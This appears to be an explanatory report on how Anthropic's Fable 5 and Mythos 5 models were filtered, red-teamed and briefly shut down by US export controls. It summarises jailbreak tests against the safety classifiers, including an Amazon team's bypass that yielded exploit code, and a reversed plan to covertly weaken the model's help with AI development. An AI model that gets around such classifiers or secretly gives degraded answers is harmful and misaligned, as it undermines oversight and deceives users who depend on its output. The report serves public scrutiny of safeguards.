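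Anthropic trained the hacking classifier on examples of harmful exchanges, then added imitations of jailbreaks and attacks that its own automated systems had written. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works alone, because these make large-scale abuse possible. Another filter targeted distillation, and a fourth, at first hidden from users, covered the development of frontier AI.

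In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers a flagged request and the user sees a notice about the switch. In the API, developers have to turn this fallback on. If they don't, a blocked request returns the category of the block, and their software can then retry with another model. A product that neither uses fallback nor retries may stop in the middle of a job.

Falling back to a weaker model prevents harm only if that model is worse at the dangerous work. Anthropic tested this with 250 attempts to exploit known flaws in Firefox. Without filters, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of them and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

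Fable 5's filters can also be slow to react. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks against the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. Much of that early work may have been harmless preparation, such as reading code. Still, an attacker could get some help from the stronger model before the switch, and a legitimate tester could lose access to it partway through a test.

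### The safety margin

No classifier sorts every request correctly, so Anthropic has to choose which mistakes to accept. For Fable 5, it blocks requests that look clearly dangerous and also many that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". If it blocked only the clearly dangerous ones, some attackers would get through by making their requests look slightly safer. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

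After Fable 5 returned from the export-control shutdown in July, Anthropic published the four categories that the hacking classifier should distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
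| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, reading logs, analysing malware, installing patches | Allow, with some false positives |

The second category includes the daily work of many security professionals. The bank's permission separates a tester it hired from a criminal, and a classifier can't check for that permission by reading the conversation.

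Anthropic allows Fable 5 to look for flaws that widely available models could also find, but not for flaws that only Fable 5 could find. This rule applies OpenAI's marginal-risk argument for gpt-oss to individual requests. It is sensible for preventing misuse, but it makes Fable 5 least useful to defenders where its lead over rival models is largest.

The margin initially covered almost all of biology. Anthropic had concluded that the unfiltered model could not replace world-class experts in designing new biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. One reason was an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease or related fields, and three were general microbiologists. The pairs had 16 hours for work that graders estimated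 would take an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. This suggests that the model may have closed most of the gap between generalists and specialists, though six pairs are too few to be sure. It doesn't show that generalists did better, because the same result would happen by chance one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference.

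Anthropic also argued that harmful biology is hard to distinguish from legitimate research. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A state weapons programme could describe its work in similar terms. Anthropic dealt with this problem by using the broad filter, which also blocked vaccine makers.

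### How hard the filters were to break

Anthropic distinguishes between a jailbreak that works for one task and a universal jailbreak, which unlocks most or all hacking tasks. It expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and wanted any remaining jailbreaks to be so slow and costly that it would notice them before they were widely used. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that a bug bounty, which pays people for successful attacks, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The system card describes that test and several others in more detail.

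| Test | What the testers attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two single-task jailbreaks, neither universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
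| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days to adapt one method | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of short tasks completed |

The 1,000 hours therefore went into attacking a different model. Anthropic used the same classifier in the bounty but had to train a separate probe for Opus 4.8. It also acknowledges that participants had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not rewind a conversation after a block. Criminals using Fable 5 through the API would not face the same limits.

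The private bounty targeted Fable 5, but 2,000 failed submissions don't rule out rare successes. If the submissions were independent and equally likely to succeed, the result would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.15% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who automated 10,000 attempts might succeed about 15 times, though Anthropic could close the account long before then.

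The strongest evidence of a weakness comes from the UK institute, whose team wrote a jailbreak for single questions in hours. Another outside partner had tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and got no harmful answers, so resisting published attacks evidently doesn't guarantee that a filter will resist a new one. But the institute could not reliably get the model to complete long attacks, which matter more because they let one person do the work of a team. It called its results interim and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the jailbreak took.

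The tests with an automated attacker, which could rewind after a block, give the best comparison with Anthropic's earlier products. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their usual filters, compared with 5% with Fable 5. Many of the tasks were simple, so the 5% does not measure how often serious attacks would succeed. The tests still support Anthropic's claim that the new filters were much harder to get past than the old ones.

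All of these tests involved trying to persuade the model to help. Someone who stole the model's weights would not need a jailbreak, and Anthropic thought a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting the unfiltered biology capabilities that way.

### What "under 5% of sessions" hides

Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions (whole conversations or jobs) on average. That average covers every kind of customer, so it is a poor guide to how often the filters affect people who work in the filtered fields.

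In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sessions, biologists and security workers account for 30. If the filters trigger in 27 of those 30 sessions and in 15 of the other 970, the overall rate is 4.2%, but the specialists see a fallback in 90% of their sessions and everyone else in about 1.5%. Anthropic's figure could therefore be correct even if Fable 5 were nearly useless for biology, and Anthropic later wrote that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research.

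Counting sessions also treats a session with one flagged request out of fifty the same as one with all fifty flagged. The figure can fall even if the filters haven't improved, because a biologist who gives up on Fable 5 and goes straight to an Opus model no longer adds flagged sessions to the count.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary that calls the filters "overeager", points out that users could still choose Opus 4.8 on the same terms as before. In that sense the launch took nothing away from specialists, but they were at a disadvantage to the vetted partners who had Mythos 5, and they couldn't easily tell beforehand which model would do their work.

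The filters also affect ordinary programming. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, compares Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the next versions of the two products. Both use the same weights, but Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer's command line. According to paddo, Anthropic attributes the lower score to the hacking filters in a footnote, and the tasks had nothing to do with hacking.

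### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones. In another invented example, 1,000 of 10 million requests are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests stops 990 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests, it stops about 100,000 of those, or roughly 100 for every harmful request it stops. If it wrongly flags 0.1%, it stops about 10,000, or roughly ten for every harmful one. It would stop equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests only if it wrongly flagged about 0.01% of the harmless ones, or one in 10,000.

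A second stage can remove many of these errors. Suppose the first filter flags the 990 harmful and 100,000 harmless requests, and a second one clears 90% of the harmless ones while blocking 99% of the harmful ones. About 10,000 harmless requests remain blocked, and the filters still stop about 980 of the 990 harmful requests.

The same arithmetic shows the downside of a wider safety margin. Suppose widening it raises the share of harmful requests blocked from 99% to 99.9%, and the share of harmless requests blocked from 1% to 2%. The filter then blocks nine more harmful requests and about 100,000 more harmless ones. This is worth doing only if the average harmful request causes at least 11,000 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one.

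A very wide margin seems reasonable for requests for help with an engineered virus, since a false positive usually means only that a scientist gets a weaker answer. It seems much less reasonable for routine security work, such as a hacking question that Opus 4.8 could have answered anyway.

A small error rate per request can also add up over a session. If each harmless request has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering the filter, a session of 50 has about a 5% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Real errors are not independent but cluster in certain subjects, so most users will see fewer false positives and some will see many more.

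### Thirty days of stored business data

Anthropic also began keeping all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 prompts and answers for 30 days. It already kept individual subscribers' data for a time, so the change mainly affected businesses. Many had contracts for zero data retention, under which Anthropic analysed their data and then discarded it. Forrester told clients that the new rule overrode those contracts, with no way to opt out, even for businesses that used the model through another company's platform.

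The rule addressed a weakness in checking one conversation at a time. For example, an attacker might use one account to study a company's login system, a second to write a harmless-looking program and a third to adapt it. Each conversation could pass the filters, and someone could see the plan only by comparing all three. Stored data can also reveal that someone is using a customer's stolen password, because activity on the account changes. Anthropic said it would use the data only for safety, including to find false positives. It also said it would log every time an employee looked at the data and delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

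Regulated firms generally accepted the reasoning behind the rule but found it hard to accommodate, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A bank that lets a new supplier store sensitive data may have to notify its customers and amend its contracts. Other rules limit who may read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, so even a careful reviewer at Anthropic might not be allowed to see them. GitHub left Fable 5 off by default, which let its customers consider the terms before turning it on.

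Forrester also worried that safety monitoring could bring customers' data closer to the government, because the 30 days matched a period in a White House order. But Forrester itself described the order as covering companies' voluntary sharing of models before release, not customers' prompts, so the matching numbers are weak evidence of a connection. Forrester had a better point about control, since Anthropic alone decides how sensitive the filters are, even though customers depend on them.

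Competition gave Anthropic another reason to compromise. In August, OpenAI began testing a system that looks for patterns of misuse while preserving zero data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers can keep the data on their own infrastructure or let OpenAI store it, encrypted with keys the customers control. OpenAI receives a narrow safety signal but does not see the prompts or answers.

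On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers, including members of a security group for the largest US banks. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, while Anthropic's automated monitoring checks a rolling window of it. Warnings go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. The service is free, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

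Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that this means more work for the customer, whose staff must now investigate the warnings. The arrangement should work well against a dishonest employee or a stolen password. It offers less protection if the customer's management is behind the misuse, because the warning goes to the people responsible. Anthropic therefore still has to be careful about which firms it accepts.

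The new system was not ready immediately, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention in the meantime. The exception still applied when Fable 5.2 came out in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. For Mythos 5.2, the exception covered only eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had zero retention.

These exceptions are hard to reconcile with the original rule. In June, Anthropic considered monitoring across conversations important enough to override its customers' contracts, but from September it let some customers use even stronger models without this monitoring. Established firms are probably less likely to misuse a model deliberately. But criminals have reason to steal a bank's credentials, and Anthropic itself had named stolen business credentials as a threat that is difficult to detect without such monitoring.

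### Fewer blocks by November 2026

Anthropic had promised at launch to reduce false positives, but its first change was to retrain the hacking classifier to block one more technique. It did this in response to a report from Amazon, before Fable 5 returned in July.

The largest improvement came on 7 August, when Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to recognise harmless subjects in more detail, using rules it had rewritten with advice from outside experts. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Patients could now ask about laboratory results, students could study biology and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Fable 5 still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so drug developers gained little. Flagged biology requests now went to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8.

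Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. According to its system card, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, yet the filters produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Both can be true if the classifier has become better at telling similar requests apart. Fable 5.1's filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. A customer whose request triggers the filter by mistake may therefore get a model that is both less capable and easier to attack.

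Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Hacking blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks were in those two fields, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have concerned hacking.

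These percentages measure changes in the number of blocks, not false-positive rates. A filter can block fewer requests because it makes fewer mistakes or because it misses more harmful ones. Anthropic says the new filters are as robust as the old ones. If so, most of the reduction would be a gain for users. To check this, outsiders would need the share of harmless requests blocked and the share of harmful ones missed, with both versions tested on the same requests.

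As Fable improves, false positives can become worse for customers, because a fallback model kept weak enough to be safe falls further behind with each new version. Fable 5.2 still sends flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8, which is several versions old, although Anthropic also sells Opus 5.5. One likely reason is that Opus 5.5 is too good at hacking. With its safeguards off, it rediscovered 81.3% of 1,829 known software flaws, not far behind Mythos 5.2 at 89.6%.

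Specialists have more ways around the filters than they did in June. Anthropic now runs a programme for the life sciences similar to its Cyber Verification Program. According to Pogorelec, large firms that use Claude Enterprise can also run Mythos 5.2, the unfiltered model, inside Claude Security without joining the cybersecurity programme. They can use it there to scan their code for flaws and track repairs, which is much narrower than open-ended conversation with the model.

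## The hidden limits on AI development work in Fable 5

Users of Fable 5 saw a notice when a hacking or biology filter passed their request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic at first planned to limit help with frontier AI development without notifying users. Fable 5 would still answer these requests under its own name but give less effective help.

Anthropic disclosed the limits in the 319-page system card it published with the model on 9 June 2026, and Willison (2026) quoted the passage the next day. The passage gave three examples of affected work: building the software for a model's first and largest stage of training, linking many computers to train one model, and designing AI chips. Anthropic could weaken the model's help by rewriting the user's request before the model read it, adding numbers to the model's internal activations to push them in a chosen direction, or retraining a small part of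 its weights. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The few organisations affected could still have received weaker help on many of their requests. If 0.1% of organisations made all the affected requests and sent 0.1% of total traffic, 30% of their requests would have been affected. If they were heavier users and sent 1% of total traffic, the figure would have been 3%.

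Anthropic imposed the limits mainly because recent models could speed up the development of their successors. It worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would also restrain the developers most willing to break those terms.

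In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that the underlying model was not close to replacing Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, and said it had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. A model that meets neither threshold can still help a rival, for example by repairing the rival's training code. But the safety argument for limiting that kind of help depends on the rival being less careful than Anthropic, and the limit applied to requests by subject, regardless of the sender's safety record.

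### Protest and reversal

Researchers began to protest within hours, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that the limits could also hold back people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

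On 10 June, Anthropic said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It said the limit would now work like the hacking and biology filters, with a visible fallback. The next day, it replaced the description in the system card and recorded the change in a changelog.

Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development. The company kept it, and by autumn its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* described a visible limit on a narrow set of tasks, including writing low-level programs for certain non-standard chips.

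### Why Anthropic hid the limit

In a post that Willison reproduced, Anthropic explained why it hid the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can target fewer requests, which let Anthropic launch quickly with very few false positives.

A rival's engineer who sees enough notices that a request was restricted will know roughly which requests trigger the limits. The developer therefore has to restrict a wider range of requests, including some ordinary research. Without notices the engineer learns much less, so the developer can restrict only the requests it fears most.

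Suppose customers send 10 million requests, of which 100,000 concern machine learning. A hidden limit that affects 0.03% of all requests weakens 3,000 answers, but everyone who sent a machine learning request has to wonder whether they got the model's best answer. A visible limit ten times as broad diverts 30,000 requests, but the people who sent them know to try another tool, and those who sent the other 70,000 know that the filter left their requests alone.

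Hiding the limit also works best against people with few resources. A large lab can afford to repeat important work with several models and may notice that one answer is oddly weak, while a student probably can't afford the extra runs.

The visible filter may not have needed to be as broad as Anthropic feared. In June the company warned Goldman that users might see more false positives. By September, its help page listed AI development among the subjects with the lowest false-positive rates, along with biology and distillation. The page gives no figures, and it was easy to have a lower rate than the hacking filter. Still, users can report a visible block that seems wrong, and Anthropic uses these reports to narrow its filters. Nobody could have reported a false positive from the hidden limit, so outsiders had no way to check that there were few.

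### What a hidden limit does to a test

Suppose a researcher gives Fable 5 a set of 100 equally hard AI engineering tasks, of which the full model would solve 70. A hidden limit cuts the success rate to 40% on half the tasks, so the researcher records a score of 55. A weaker model with no limit could also score 55, and the researcher can't tell the two apart without knowing which tasks the limit affected. With Llama 4, people could find the mismatch by testing the model they had downloaded, but testing the released Fable 5 would not have shown a researcher which version had answered.

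Visible fallback removes much of this problem. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic also reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% on its own. Readers can see that the filters probably caused part of the gap, and testers can examine the diverted trials separately.

Besides affecting the researcher, an artificially low score would lead a government assessing a public model to underestimate how much it could speed up AI development. Anthropic could give selected evaluators the full model, but other researchers could not check their results by testing Fable 5.

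Experiments that use the model as a tool would also be harder to interpret. Suppose a doctoral student asks Fable 5 to write code for a new training method that uses less memory, and the method does worse than the old one. The idea may be bad, Fable 5 may have made an ordinary mistake, or the limit may have weakened the code. To find out, the student would have to rewrite the code without Fable 5. A student without time for that might abandon a good idea or publish a misleading result.

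The limit could also have hidden a safety problem. Anthropic's system card covers the risk that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers. One sign of this would be unexpectedly poor help with AI research, but Anthropic was already planning to make the model's help worse. Developers who noticed the poor help would not have known whether the cause was misalignment or Anthropic's policy.

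### Safety, competition and who keeps the full model

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert found the visible hacking and biology filters frustrating but consistent, and asked why AI research did not have the same kind of filter. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI". He also suspected that Anthropic was entrenching its commercial lead, and said he could no longer trust its best model in his own field. After the reversal, he credited Anthropic with acting quickly but said this did not fully restore trust.

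The visible filter resolved Lambert's question but could not settle his suspicion about Anthropic's motives, because slowing rivals serves both safety and profit. Just over a week before the launch, Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares, which gave it a reason to protect its lead but doesn't show that the safety concern was false.

Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a ban on building competing systems was standard in the industry (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026). It also cited national security, saying the limits stopped foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. This explains the restriction on chip work better than it explains the other limits. The original passage expressed concern about other AI developers in general, which would include American ones.

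Customers can read a ban in the terms of service before they pay, choose another supplier, or dispute an accusation that they broke it. With the hidden limit, a customer could have paid for Fable 5 and received deliberately weaker work without knowing it. A classifier may also catch people who are not breaking the terms, such as a university group that studies large-scale training but has no plans for a competing model.

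Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected most to Anthropic keeping the full model for its own research. He thought the policy contradicted Anthropic's stated aim, though he did not want to slow AI himself. In a passage Willison reproduced, Howard argued that a lab that has the best model and wants to slow self-improving AI should let everyone else use the model but not use it for frontier development itself. The frontier would then not advance, he argued, and no lab would gain a dangerous amount of power.

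His proposal would reduce the imbalance of power, but it would not necessarily stop the frontier from advancing. A rival that used the model could overtake Anthropic, and the leading lab could still make progress with older models and human researchers. But Howard did identify an inconsistency, since Anthropic's system card reports that the company used the unrestricted model extensively before release, including for AI research. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect said it felt as though Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. If the aim is to slow AI development, limiting only outsiders achieves part of it at best and increases the leading lab's advantage.

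### Rivals that copy a model's abilities

Labs also want to stop rivals from training on their models' answers without permission. This technique, called distillation, is normal, and companies use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

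In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). By September, it had reported five campaigns totaling nearly 200 million exchanges, 151 million of them by Alibaba (Begeek, *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude*, 2026). These totals measure the volume of copying, not how much it improved the rivals' models. DeepSeek's share in the February report was about 150,000 exchanges, but it included examples of step-by-step reasoning, which may be more useful than ordinary answers.

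Anthropic's main safety argument against copying is that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Lawfare reported that the company's letter about Alibaba also warned that copying would help Chinese companies match Mythos Preview's hacking ability sooner. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in preventing copying, which lets rivals catch up for a fraction of the cost. Osmonbekov (2026) noted that US export controls do not cover such copying.

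Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". He told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that the whole industry uses distillation. This is true, but it doesn't answer the charge of using fraudulent accounts. Lambert thought Anthropic had published too little for outsiders to fully believe its claims. If Chinese labs were simply paying for ordinary answers in breach of the terms, he had little sympathy for companies that wanted governments to act.

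US agencies have since backed the labs. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory, names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy. It also states that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, which would mean that Fable 5's distillation filter did not stop it.

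Some of the advisory's details are less convincing. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so GPT-5 could have helped only with later versions. The advisory's list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI's licence lets anyone use. Neither detail disproves the wider accusation, but outsiders have reason to ask for more of the evidence.

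### What the defences cost honest users

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and labs often hide it or show only a summary. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, active since early July, to extract this hidden reasoning. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI later tested how much such reasoning helps someone copy a model. OpenAI trained one copy of a model on full reasoning and another on the summaries and answers that users see. The copy trained on full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests.

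The experiment supports hiding the reasoning, though it doesn't show that summaries are useless to a copier. When the reasoning is hidden, honest developers lose one way to find out where an answer went wrong, and researchers lose evidence of whether a model is misbehaving. OpenAI left gpt-oss's reasoning visible partly for that research. Fable 5's filter also covers attempts to extract its summarised thinking, so a researcher who studies how the model explains itself may look like a copier.

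Regional bans affect people because of where they are or who owns their employer. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A shop's software team in Singapore can lose access because its parent company is Chinese, even if it has never trained a model. Researchers in China can't independently test Claude through an ordinary account. The ban did not prevent the campaigns that Anthropic reported, although it may have made them more expensive.

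Distillation filters detect patterns across requests, because a single request may be harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A university that runs a large benchmark also sends many similar prompts, though usually from fewer accounts. Anthropic has tightened checks on education, security research and start-up accounts because fraudsters often exploited them, so honest students and small firms also face more checks. It also charges for requests that the distillation or AI development filter blocks before any answer, so a user whose request is wrongly blocked this way loses money as well as time.

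According to 新智元, OpenAI bans whole networks of linked accounts, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week. This makes it harder for someone copying a model to carry on with their remaining accounts. But if OpenAI mistakenly links an honest developer to a network, the developer could lose a working product overnight. OpenAI could limit the damage by stating the reason for a ban and hearing appeals quickly.

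The US agencies also recommend that labs "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. Anthropic had said in February that it was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for copying without making them worse for legitimate customers. Altering answers for suspected copiers is easier to defend than Fable 5's hidden limit, because the lab acts on evidence about an account instead of restricting a whole subject. But an honest evaluator whom the lab wrongly suspects might still publish a score for a weakened model without knowing it. Labs could reduce this risk by promising registered evaluators unaltered answers and letting an outside auditor check how often legitimate users get altered answers.

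## The US export-control order that shut Fable 5 down

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it. On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, including Americans. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter hacking filter.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon got past one of Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also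 told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking skills of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want a shutdown. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

The two sides describe the next day differently. An official told Axios that the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by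 about 10 p.m.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Officials had also approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that they suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency had reportedly been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so Amazon's report may have hastened a decision that some officials already wanted.

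Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the Commerce Department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

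Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers the letter cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

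The order applied to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. A Canadian engineer in Boston on a work visa therefore needed a licence to use Fable 5, but a Canadian with permanent residence did not.

The order's weakest legal point is its assumption that using a hosted model is an export. Users of Fable 5 send requests and receive answers, but never receive the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

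The government could reply that a foreign rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that people can also reverse-engineer an ordinary compiled program, yet the rules exclude such programs from deemed exports. Rozenshtein suggests another defence, that some of the model's answers, such as attack code, might be controlled technology. That would justify controlling those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block such answers.

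On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He was describing the rules for "is informed" letters. Four members of Congress had already asked whether the power to impose interim controls came with a separate duty to consult other agencies and notify the public, and his answer did not settle that question.

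### Why a ban on foreigners stopped everyone

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address can suggest that someone is in Boston, but neither it nor a payment card shows whether that person is an American citizen. Business customers made checking harder because they can build Fable 5 into products whose users Anthropic never deals with. The order took effect immediately and threatened criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic could not keep the model running while it designed a check.

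The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that such a ban could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

The letter of 26 June avoided both difficulties. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes its terms, which exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic then had to know only which organisation a user worked for. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

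Mythos 5 had fewer filters than Fable 5 but came back first. The government could rely on knowing who would use Mythos 5. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, and its safety depended much more on the filters that Amazon's researchers had just bypassed.

### What the Amazon report proved

The White House AI adviser David Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed export controls after Amodei refused. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor.

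*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models, weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anyone who had downloaded Kimi K2.7 could therefore get these results while Fable 5 was offline.

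Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs Luta Security. She had long experience judging such findings and had built Microsoft's first bug bounty. After reading the report, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked for help that defenders routinely need.

The government is right about the danger only if the technique works on harder tasks than those in the report. An attacker gains nothing from using it to find easy flaws that weaker models also find. But if the technique also gets Fable 5 to find flaws that no other model can, the risk is real, and repeating the easy tasks on other models would not reveal it. The direct test is to try the technique on the harder flaws and count how often the filters stop it. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest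 models, but its post includes no results from such a test.

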